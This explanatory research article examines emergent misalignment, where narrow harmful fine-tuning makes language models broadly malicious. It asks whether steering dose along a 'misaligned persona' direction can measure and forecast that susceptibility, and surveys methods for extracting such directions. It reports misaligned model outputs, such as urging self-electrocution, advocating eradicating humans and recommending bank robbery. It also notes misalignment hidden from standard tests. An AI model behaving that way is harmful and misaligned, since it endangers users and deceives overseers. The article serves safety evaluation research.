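# Steering strength as a measure of how close a language model lies to a misaligned persona

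## Misaligned personas, activation steering and the proposed measure

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears in a language model after it is fine-tuned on narrow harmful data. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the first case in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without warning the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the results: the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get quick cash and advocated eradicating humans.

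Most answers stayed normal. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the misaligned share was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues ran a control with the same flawed code but had the user request it for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. So the insecure code alone can't explain the misalignment, and what the example implies about the assistant's intentions seems to matter a good deal.

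Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause misalignment. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance was asked for ten ways to make money quickly. Its list started with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting, while the original model had suggested freelancing.

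Models vary a lot in how badly such training affects them. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned in both of their training runs. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and scored the change from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst attainable). Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Schreiber and Goldstein found larger models more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size.

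A popular explanation is that these models contain a misaligned persona, a consistent harmful character that a model can adopt across unrelated topics. If so, it makes sense to ask how far a model's usual assistant character is from this persona, and whether anyone can measure that distance before the harmful training.

### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a list of numbers, and each layer of the network computes an update from that list and adds it back in. This list is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the model's activations. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open model that Nadaf studied, has 48 layers and uses a list of 5,120 numbers for each token.

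A list of 5,120 numbers is a point in a 5,120-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space. Some directions correspond to recognisable properties. In tests of Anthropic's *persona vectors*, the activations' position along an "evil" direction before the answer began predicted whether the answer would be evil. A persona direction is a vector associated with a persona. Researchers usually get one by subtracting the average activations on ordinary answers from those on in-character answers, or by taking it from a sparse autoencoder.

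A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features (or "latents") from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used one with about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active at a time, for Llama-3.1-8B. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used one with 2.1 million features for GPT-4o. They named the feature that most strongly controlled misalignment "toxic persona", because the texts that activate it most are usually toxic speech by morally questionable characters.

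Activation steering uses a direction to change behaviour. While the model generates text, the experimenter replaces the residual stream with

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one chosen layer for one token, v is the direction, α is a number the experimenter picks, and h' is what the next layer receives. The addition normally happens at every token. A positive α pushes the model towards the persona and a negative α pushes it away. Steering doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so setting α to zero restores the original model.

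The size of the push is α times the length of v, so α alone is not comparable between vectors of different lengths. This is why Vetter and colleagues had to use different values of α for different model families. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead scaled their steering vectors to the average norm (length) of the activations at the layer being steered. Here, "dose" means the size of the added vector in a stated unit, usually this average norm. A dose of 0.2 is an added vector one fifth as long as a typical activation.

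Nadaf steered a model that had no harmful fine-tuning, using a persona direction taken from that same model. As the steering strength α increased from zero over five settings, the share of misaligned answers was 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. This result comes from only one model, and OpenAI, which compares steering to a "blunt instrument", warns that answers sometimes become incoherent or stop abruptly at strengths that produce misalignment.

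Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to give W + BA. At rank 32, a common setting, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. For a square W with 5,120 rows, LoRA then trains about 330,000 numbers, compared with about 26 million in full fine-tuning.

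The choice between low-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning can determine whether misalignment appears. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with each method, and 3.4% of answers were misaligned after low-rank LoRA, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Researchers who report how easily a model becomes misaligned therefore have to specify how they trained it.

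### How an answer counts as misaligned

These experiments produce thousands of answers, so a second language model, the judge, rates each one from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Most studies follow Betley and colleagues in counting an answer as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is at least 50. A fluent plan for robbing a bank would therefore count, but the coherence threshold excludes a violent jumble of words.

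That second condition is important in steering experiments because a large enough push in any direction makes the text incoherent. Wang et al. and Vetter et al. both accept a steering strength only if no more than 10% of the answers are incoherent.

The misalignment rate is the share of sampled answers that the judge rates both misaligned and coherent, but studies use different denominators. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated one of the original experiments, the rate was 6.6% of coherent answers and 4.8% of all answers. Steering can make this gap much wider. One step beyond the range of doses that Nadaf had set, 87% of the remaining coherent answers were misaligned, but the rate as a share of all answers had fallen because so few coherent answers were left.

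The cut-off at 30 is also crude, because Nadaf's judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so the rate mostly counted how often it gave one particular score. Wang and colleagues use a different and stricter grader, which checks for malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, and their percentages aren't comparable with anyone else's. A single rate also doesn't show which kinds of misbehaviour produced it. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight standard questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed substantially on at least one of eight specific behaviours, most often deception.

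### The two claims

In steering experiments, researchers usually increase the strength until a behaviour appears, then study the behaviour. The proposed measure uses the strength itself as the result. An evaluator raises the steering dose from zero and records the onset dose, which is the smallest dose at which the misalignment rate passes a stated threshold while the text stays coherent. Two separate claims can then be made, and they are easy to confuse.

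The distance claim is that the onset dose measures how close the misaligned persona lies to the model's normal state. The smaller the push needed to flip the model's behaviour, the closer the persona is supposed to be. The claim concerns the model as it stands, with no training involved. The spatial language has some basis. Lu and colleagues extracted vectors for hundreds of character roles in three open models and found that the default assistant sits at one extreme of the main axis along which the roles vary. They concluded that training only loosely tethers a model to that region. But the position of a character's vector and the push needed to bring that character out are different measurements, and they need not agree.

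The prediction claim is that models with a lower onset dose are more susceptible to fine-tuning, meaning that a fixed fine-tuning recipe produces more misalignment in them, or that they need less training to reach a set rate of misalignment.

If fine-tuning moves a model along the same directions that steering uses, then a model that needs less steering to become misaligned might also need less training. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a persona already in the model, because such a persona makes the bad advice more probable and so lowers the training loss (the error that training reduces). Nadaf removed a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune, and the final misalignment rate was 0.0% instead of 27.7%. Removing random directions made almost no difference.

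The argument has a gap, though, because steering adds a fixed vector regardless of the training data, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever way reduces the loss on a particular dataset. Drake and Eberstadt found that a direction that produces misaligned answers when added during generation did not install the misalignment when they steered towards it during training. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the whole persona account. They found no misalignment direction that transfers between different misaligned models. Instead, the closer a question lay to the training data in the original model's representations, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be (an average rank correlation of -0.73 between distance and "evilness" over 12 settings). If they are right, a measure computed without the training data leaves out something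 important.

So the onset dose could measure a model's distance from the misaligned persona without predicting its susceptibility. It could also predict susceptibility for a reason unrelated to distance, such as some models being easy to disturb by any method.

### Why ordinary tests are not enough

The usual way to check a model is to ask it questions and count the bad answers. For a well-behaved model the count is zero or close to it, and a count of zero doesn't show how much it would take to make the model answer badly.

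In experiments by Vetter and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored 0.00% misaligned on the standard questions after fine-tuning on sound medical advice. After fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, Gemma scored 35.00% and Qwen 20.74%. This gap could not have been predicted from the two zeros, though its exact size should be treated with some caution because each score comes from a single training run with 240 sampled answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a larger increase, from 0.0% to 40.7%, for Llama-3.3-70B after fine-tuning on risky financial advice.

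A better alignment score before harmful fine-tuning doesn't appear to protect a model. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), harmful fine-tuning also misaligned models whose earlier training had substantially lowered their misalignment rates. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment (a correlation of -0.60). They caution that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

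Ordinary tests can also miss existing misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, 25.0% were misaligned.

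An onset dose would be useful because it can differ between two models that both score zero. The alternative is to fine-tune the model on harmful data and measure the result. That gives a direct answer, but only for the dataset and recipe tried, and Domingues and colleagues needed 104 fine-tuned models to cover eight models and 13 datasets. The dose is worth measuring if it takes less compute than fine-tuning and holds across datasets, which is why the prediction claim matters so much.

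### Two readings of a fragile character

Suppose a model does flip at a small dose. Two quite different things could be wrong with it.

The model could be brittle in general, holding the assistant character so weakly that it gives way under many kinds of pressure, with malice just one of the possible results. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) takes a similar view, in which narrow fine-tuning erodes the safety training and lets earlier misalignment resurface. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to represent characters and keep them apart.

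Alternatively, the model could contain a second coherent character that something has switched on. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe in *The Persona Selection Model* how such a character might get there. A model first learns from its original training text to simulate many people and fictional characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on insecure code then shifts the Assistant towards the sort of person who would write it, and someone who slips security holes into another person's program is more likely to be malicious in other ways. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats emergent misalignment as a change of character, because the models keep their general abilities.

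Both readings can be partly true, as Costa and Vicente allow, and some models fit neither neatly. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found fine-tuned models that produce harmful answers while identifying themselves as aligned AI systems, which is unexpected if the models have adopted a coherent villainous persona. According to Drake and Eberstadt, erosion and the strengthening of a specific persona produce the same outward behaviour, and only measurements on the activations can distinguish them.

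A low onset dose could mean that the model is generally brittle or that it has a second character, and the two call for different repairs. A generally brittle model should also lose its usual character at low doses along directions unrelated to malice, and the sensible repair would be to strengthen the assistant character as a whole. If the trouble is a second character, only the persona direction and closely related ones should have this effect at low doses, and a developer would want to weaken that character. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases from the onset dose along one direction, and needs to compare it with doses along other directions in the same model.

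## What a steering dose measures

An onset dose can be small for more than one reason. A simple linear model, used only as an illustration and with invented numbers, helps to distinguish them.

Take a question with two possible answers, one aligned and one misaligned. The aligned answer leads by a gap m in log-odds, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable it is than the other. A gap of 3 makes it about 20 times more probable, and a gap of 6 about 400 times. Each unit of dose closes an amount g of the gap, where g is the model's sensitivity to the persona direction. At dose d, the aligned answer still leads by

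m − g × d

so the two answers become equally probable at a dose of m/g. This is the onset dose if the threshold is a misalignment rate of 50%.

Some evidence supports this form. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar equation to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether it would say certain statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath, and recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They varied both the steering strength and the number of in-character answers already in the prompt. At steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. However, a yes-or-no question is much simpler than open-ended advice.

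### Gap and sensitivity

Suppose model A has m = 6 and g = 3, while model B has m = 3 and g = 1.5. Both have an onset dose of 2, but their misalignment rates differ at every other dose:

| Dose | Model A (m = 6, g = 3) | Model B (m = 3, g = 1.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 81.8% |

The two models are equally close to flipping in the narrow sense that a push of the same length flips either one. But model A has a large gap and a high sensitivity, while model B has a small gap.

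The difference matters when something other than steering changes the odds. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering and examples in the prompt have additive effects on the log-odds. A prompt that moves the log-odds by 3 towards the misaligned answer would bring model B to even odds without steering, but in model A the aligned answer would still be 20 times more probable.

The tie also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 10% instead of 50%, the onset dose is about 1.3 for model A and 0.5 for model B. Reporting a single onset dose therefore omits useful information.

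*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the gap without steering, using the model's loss on a matched pair of written answers. This works even if the misaligned answer is too rare to turn up in a sample. The slope of the log-odds against the dose then gives the sensitivity.

The examples used to build a steering vector may not be good predictors of sensitivity to steering. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. The separation between a behaviour's positive and negative examples barely correlated (-0.045) with how strongly steering brought the behaviour out. They compared behaviours within one model, so separation could still correlate with sensitivity across models.

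### Why a small dose could mean easy fine-tuning

The best argument for the prediction claim is that fine-tuning can produce the same shift in the activations as steering, and that a smaller shift takes a smaller change to the weights.

Let W be a weight matrix that writes its output into the residual stream, and let x be its input for one token. Steering adds αv to the output. To get the same result from the weights, training has to find a change ΔW such that ΔW x = αv. A matrix can't stretch a vector by more than the matrix's own norm (here, the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so

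‖ΔW‖ ≥ α‖v‖ / ‖x‖

The matrix αvxᵀ/‖x‖² reaches this minimum exactly. It has rank one, because all its columns are multiples of v, so even the smallest LoRA adapter can represent it. In *Learning without training*, a study of how prompt text can act like a weight change, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that the minimum is unique. If x has length 10, a shift of length 2 requires a weight change of at least 0.2, and a shift of length 4 at least 0.4. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights and moves in small steps, so, all else being equal, it should reach the smaller change sooner.

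Rank-one changes can cause emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of LoRA updates, direct weight updates and steering vectors in two models, and all three gave similar curves of log-odds against strength.

One difficulty is that steering adds the same vector at every token, while the minimal weight change shifts another input x′ by

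αv (x · x′) / ‖x‖²

An input perpendicular to x doesn't move. The argument covers broad misalignment only if fine-tuning produces roughly the same shift on unrelated questions.

Fine-tuning sometimes works partly by adding a steering vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained LoRA adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B, for tasks such as always choosing the risky option. They compared the vectors that an adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of vectors lay along the same line. Ordinary steering with an average of these vectors reproduced part of the trained behaviour.

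None of those tasks involved emergent misalignment, where the evidence is less clear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes on training questions and on evaluation questions. The formula for x′ would also roughly predict Li and colleagues' finding that questions closer to the training data draw more harmful answers.

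The equivalence also has a theoretical limit. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that steering can replicate small weight changes to a first approximation, but it uses steering vectors that vary with the input, which can do more than a fixed vector.

### The speed of training

The argument so far covers how far training has to move the model but leaves out how fast it moves. Suppose each training step moves the activations along v by an amount c, in the same unit as the dose. Call this the training drift. The number of steps to a flip is then roughly

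onset dose / c

A model with an onset dose of 2 and a drift of 0.01 per step becomes misaligned after 200 steps. A model with an onset dose of 4 and a drift of 0.04 per step becomes misaligned after 100, even though it takes twice as much steering to misalign.

Drift depends on how much moving along v reduces the loss on the training data, which researchers can measure before training (as described in a later section). Drift also depends on the training method, including the learning rate and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

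Even superficial features of the data can greatly affect how much misalignment it causes. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The code versions were on average 52.5% less effective at causing misalignment across their models and datasets.

Rao and colleagues had a similar surprise when they tried to repair a misaligned model with safe financial advice. The model realigned after only 40 examples and then stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again.

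The prediction claim holds only if drift varies less between models than the onset dose does, or is higher in models with low doses. If doses differ by a factor of two and drifts by a factor of four, ranking the models by dose could easily give the wrong order. For a given model and direction, the dose is the same whatever the dataset, so it can't explain why one dataset misaligns that model and another doesn't.

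### Where the linear model could fail

The model assumes that the log-odds change linearly with the dose. To test this, an evaluator can fit a line at small doses and check whether the flip happens where the line predicts. Bigelow and colleagues found that the effect was approximately linear for steering strengths between -1 and 1 and tapered off outside that range. In Bas and Novak's experiments, the behaviours usually strengthened and then weakened as the steering increased. Misalignment behaviours peaked lower and faded sooner than simple personas or formatting habits. If a language model flips only where the curve has already bent, m/g is the wrong formula for its onset dose. Some language models may not flip at all. Bigelow and colleagues saw no clear effect of steering in phi-4-mini-instruct, perhaps because their vectors were poor.

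Using the steering dose to measure how close a model is to a misaligned persona also assumes that training keeps moving the model along v, the direction the evaluator steered in. Saving copies of the model during training and comparing their activation shifts with v would test this. A low cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) would count against the assumption.

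The existing evidence is mixed at best. Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on different datasets. The average similarity was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice, but -0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. A dose along either the medical-advice or the insecure-code direction therefore probably wouldn't predict the effect of the other dataset.

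The direction can change even when the data stays the same. When Wang, Engels and colleagues trained steering vectors for the same task with different random seeds, the vectors had fairly low similarity. Rao and colleagues' adapter changed direction sharply about 200 steps into the first round of training, but not in later rounds, and such changes didn't consistently match changes in behaviour. A constant drift c is probably a rough average at best.

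A final assumption is that training leaves the sensitivity g unchanged. Steering the saved copies again would test this. If a model starts with an onset dose of 2 and drifts by 0.01 per step, its remaining onset dose after 100 steps should be 1, with the same slope as before. A steeper slope would mean training had made the model more sensitive. If the slope is unchanged but the remaining dose is well below 1, training has reduced the gap in some way besides this drift.

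Adila and colleagues show that fine-tuning can change what a layer computes from its input without changing the part of the input that passes straight through. Steering the layer's output changes both at once. Fine-tuning could therefore alter how later layers respond to v without moving the activations along v.

### An upper bound on the shortest push

Even if all these assumptions hold, the onset dose depends on which direction the evaluator chose. The geometry is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which decides between two labels by the sign of f(x) = w · x + b. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use the fact that the shortest push that flips its decision runs along w and has length

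|f(x)| / ‖w‖

A push at an angle θ to w must be 1/cos θ times as long as a push along w to move the same distance in the direction of w. If the cosine is 0.25, the push must be four times as long.

The steering dose along one chosen direction is likewise only an upper bound on the shortest push that would work. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the sensitivity g depends on how well the steering vector lines up with the direction that the model's preference depends on. A poorly chosen vector has a low g and therefore a high onset dose, even if a better vector would flip the model easily. A small dose shows that a small push is enough, but a large one may just mean that the evaluator picked a bad direction.

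Part of a steering vector can also add length with almost no effect on the model's answers. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment had a negligible effect on the answers. If the added vector is as long as the original, the total length rises by about 41%, and so does the measured dose for the same result.

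Comparisons between models would still hold if every model's dose were too high by the same factor, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' results for image classifiers suggest that this isn't safe to assume. They compared their own search for the shortest push with a cruder method that takes a single step. The cruder method gave average pushes of 0.035 of the image's length for CaffeNet and 0.047 for GoogLeNet, which made GoogLeNet look more robust. Their search found shorter pushes, 0.0027 and 0.0019, which reversed the order.

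The bound also applies to the weights. Reproducing the shift αv takes a weight change of at least α‖v‖/‖x‖, but fine-tuning only has to make the model misaligned, and a different shift might do that with a smaller weight change.

An evaluator could tighten the bound by trying several directions and keeping the smallest dose, or by searching directly for the shortest effective vector. But a vector optimised to change a few answers might not produce a consistent character on other topics, in which case its length would be a poor measure of how close the model lies to the misaligned persona.

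## Finding the persona direction

The quality of an onset dose depends on the quality of the direction used to measure it, so an evaluator has to find a suitable direction first. Researchers have five main methods for this. Some need only the model under test, while others need a copy that has already become misaligned, which limits what an evaluator can forecast from the resulting dose.

### Persona vectors from prompts

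Chen and colleagues set out a widely used method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The evaluator writes some system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) that tell the model to be evil and others that tell it to be harmless, then asks the same questions under both. Asked what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, a model playing the evil part might suggest keeping the cash and returning the empty wallet. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed this method with 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, which gave 100 answers per persona.

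A judge model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the evaluator discards answers that fail on either. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses Chen and colleagues' cut-off of 50 out of 100 for both. The evaluator then averages the activations at one layer over the tokens of each remaining answer, averages again over the answers, and subtracts:

v = mean(evil answers) − mean(harmless answers)

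Anything the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions, largely cancels out. The method needs only the model itself and access to its activations, not a fine-tuned copy.

The evil direction also seems to form early in training and persist. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses general text. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining and still steered the finished chat model.

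But a vector can steer successfully and still measure poorly. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. If the final vector were ideal, an early vector would need more than three times the steering strength for the same effect. The style of the prompts used to extract the vector also matters. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested evil vectors on dialogues, a vector extracted from stories raised the evil score by 25.5 points and one extracted from dialogues raised it by 18.8. The scores varied a lot between answers, but comparisons between models should still use the same extraction prompts.

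A more serious weakness is that the method requires the model to produce the trait when prompted. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract vectors for 53 traits from two open models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to produce evil answers when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, which left no evil answers from which to compute the vector. They instead extracted the vector from a publicly available fine-tune that was less prone to refuse and added it to the original model, whose average evil score then peaked at about 62 out of 100. An evaluator who had stopped at the refusal might have wrongly taken the failed extraction as evidence that the model was robust.

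Playing a part may also differ from what fine-tuning does. In fine-tuned models, Li and colleagues found a link between a question's closeness to the training data and the harm in the answer, but the link disappeared when they used a prompt to make models evil instead. A vector built from prompted answers may therefore miss part of what harmful training changes.

### Features that fine-tuning strengthens

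Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using part of the model's pretraining data. They then ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after harmful fine-tuning, and ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by their average increase in activation across nine misaligned models.

They kept the 1,000 candidates from this ranking and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. For the most promising, they adjusted the strength to keep the text coherent. This left ten features, each numbered by its rank in the original list. The toxic persona is number 10, so it was the most powerful of the ten even though nine features in the list had larger rises in activation.

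| Feature | Text associated with it |
| --- | --- |
| #10 toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| #89 sarcastic advice | Satire recommending unethical or reckless schemes |
| #31 sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic reported speech |
| #55 sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic banter |
| #340 "what not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
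| #274 conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from various franchises |
| #401 miscellaneous fiction | Narrative text of mixed genres |
| #249 understatement | Fiction that plays things down |
| #269 scathing review | Snarky negative reviews |
| #573 first-person narrative | Reflective first-person prose and dialogue |

Only the toxic persona feature looks much like a villain. The features don't all produce the same misbehaviour, so a steering strength measured along one feature applies to only one kind of misconduct. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, whereas steering with the sarcasm and satire feature did cause factual errors.

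With this method, researchers don't have to guess beforehand what the persona will be like, and they can read the texts that activate each feature. Adding the features made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation also distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

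This method needs an autoencoder for the model, at least one misaligned fine-tune, and questions that bring out the misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues also tried ranking the features by comparing activations on the fine-tuning data instead of those questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic features still ranked in the top 100, but this variant also needs the fine-tuned model.

### Directions from misaligned models

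Soligo and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method that doesn't need the autoencoder: they took a difference of mean activations from models that were already misaligned. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, did this with three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They ran an aligned and a misaligned answer to each of 50 questions through the fine-tuned model, then took the difference between the average activations for the aligned and misaligned answers.

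This method is appealing because the direction comes from a model that harmful training has misaligned, rather than from one playing a role. Steering along it raised the number of misaligned answers from 7 to 10 out of 20 in the finance model, and from 30 to 48 out of 80 in the sports model. Both models were already misaligned, so these results don't show that the same vectors would misalign the original model. Haseeb and Tahir also warn that their directions may partly reflect the content or style of the answers, all of which came from the medical model.

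Researchers who use the fine-tuned model's own answers to find the direction need enough bad answers to average. Drake and Eberstadt had between 38 and 177 bad answers for each dataset, and one of their training runs produced too few to estimate a direction.

### The circularity problem

Suppose an evaluator wants to forecast how easily training on bad medical advice would misalign a model. If the steering direction comes from a copy already fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the forecast is circular, because the direction reflects how that training changed the model. It would be no surprise if steering along it caused misalignment. The evaluator could also count the fine-tuned copy's bad answers instead of forecasting them.

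A model that resists the training gives no misaligned answers from which to compute a direction, so the most robust models drop out of the sample. Among the rest, a thoroughly misaligned model will probably yield a cleaner direction, and hence a lower dose, than a slightly misaligned one. The dose could then correlate with susceptibility even if all the original models had been equally close to the persona.

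This problem is milder for the features Wang and colleagues found. They trained the autoencoder on pretraining data, so the directions don't depend on the harmful fine-tuning, but the choice of ten features from 2.1 million does. An evaluator could reasonably choose a feature using one dataset and then use it to forecast the effect of another.

Smaller decisions can also leak information about the outcome into a forecast. Haseeb and Tahir chose layer 23 because the original and fine-tuned models differed by a large and consistent amount there. Choosing a layer this way would compromise a forecast even if the direction came from the original model, because the choice depends on the fine-tuned model.

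A forecast therefore requires the evaluator to fix the direction, layer and test questions before seeing any fine-tuning results. Nadaf did this for the directions, extracting them from the original model and saving them before using any misaligned version in the experiment.

### Reading the same text behind two descriptions

Nadaf's method is called contrastive teacher forcing. In teacher forcing, a model reads a finished text instead of writing its own. The model first answers a question under a neutral prompt. It then reads that answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as reckless and harmful, and once after a prompt describing the writer as cautious and helpful. The evaluator averages the activations over the answer's tokens in each reading and subtracts one average from the other. Since the answer is identical in both readings, the difference has to come from the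 prompts.

Nadaf used 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and recorded the activations at 24 layers. This gave 288 difference vectors per domain, which Nadaf reduced to the four directions that best summarise them. These four directions span a subspace, just as two directions span a plane.

This method needs only the original model and its activations. The model never has to write anything harmful, so the method should also work on models like gpt-oss-20b that refuse to act evil, although Nadaf tested it on only one model.

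A model can represent a reckless writer without being inclined to behave like one. Extracting the directions doesn't settle whether this model is so inclined, but steering with them did misalign it. The directions may also reflect a difference in tone between reckless people and others, so Nadaf built matching subspaces for style (such as formal versus casual) and for topic. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the persona directions shared between domains overlapped with the equivalent style directions by 0.182 and with the topic directions by 0.097, so tone is only a modest part of the persona.

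Nadaf steered with a separate set of four directions at each of three layers, so the doses aren't directly comparable with doses along a single vector at one layer.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues measured how far a model is from its default character, rather than how close it is to a particular misaligned persona. They listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They used a judge model to remove answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the mean of the role vectors.

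It requires no fine-tuned copy, but generating some 330,000 answers makes it far more expensive than a persona vector.

The Assistant Axis has the advantage of being consistent across models. The main axis of variation among the role vectors ordered the roles similarly in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair of models. The Assistant Axis lies fairly close to this main axis, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Steering strengths from different models are easier to compare if the direction represents the same thing in all of them.

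However, a model that stops being the assistant doesn't necessarily become malicious. When Lu and colleagues steered models slightly away from the assistant, the models took on other roles more readily. Steering further often produced a mystical or theatrical style. Steering strength along this axis is therefore a better measure of how firmly a model holds its default character than of how close it lies to a misaligned persona.

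Nadaf's persona directions overlap with the assistant direction, with an average cosine of 0.565. But when Nadaf removed the overlapping part and suppressed only the rest during harmful fine-tuning, the misalignment rate was still 0.0%. In that model at least, the misalignment involved something besides a general departure from the assistant.

### One direction or several

If every kind of harmful training used the same direction, a single dose could cover them all. To test whether the domains share a persona, Nadaf compared their subspaces using

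overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

where the θs are the angles between two subspaces of four directions each. The average over the six pairs of domains was 0.513. Two random subspaces of this size in 5,120 dimensions would score 4/5,120, or about 0.00078.

That is 657 times the chance level, but chance is very easy to beat here. The overlap was 0.801 among the style subspaces and 0.455 among the topic subspaces, so apparently any consistent contrast beats chance by a factor of hundreds. Nadaf also described the reckless writer in similar words in all four domains, which probably increased the overlap. The small overlap between persona and style is better evidence that the model has a distinct persona shared across domains.

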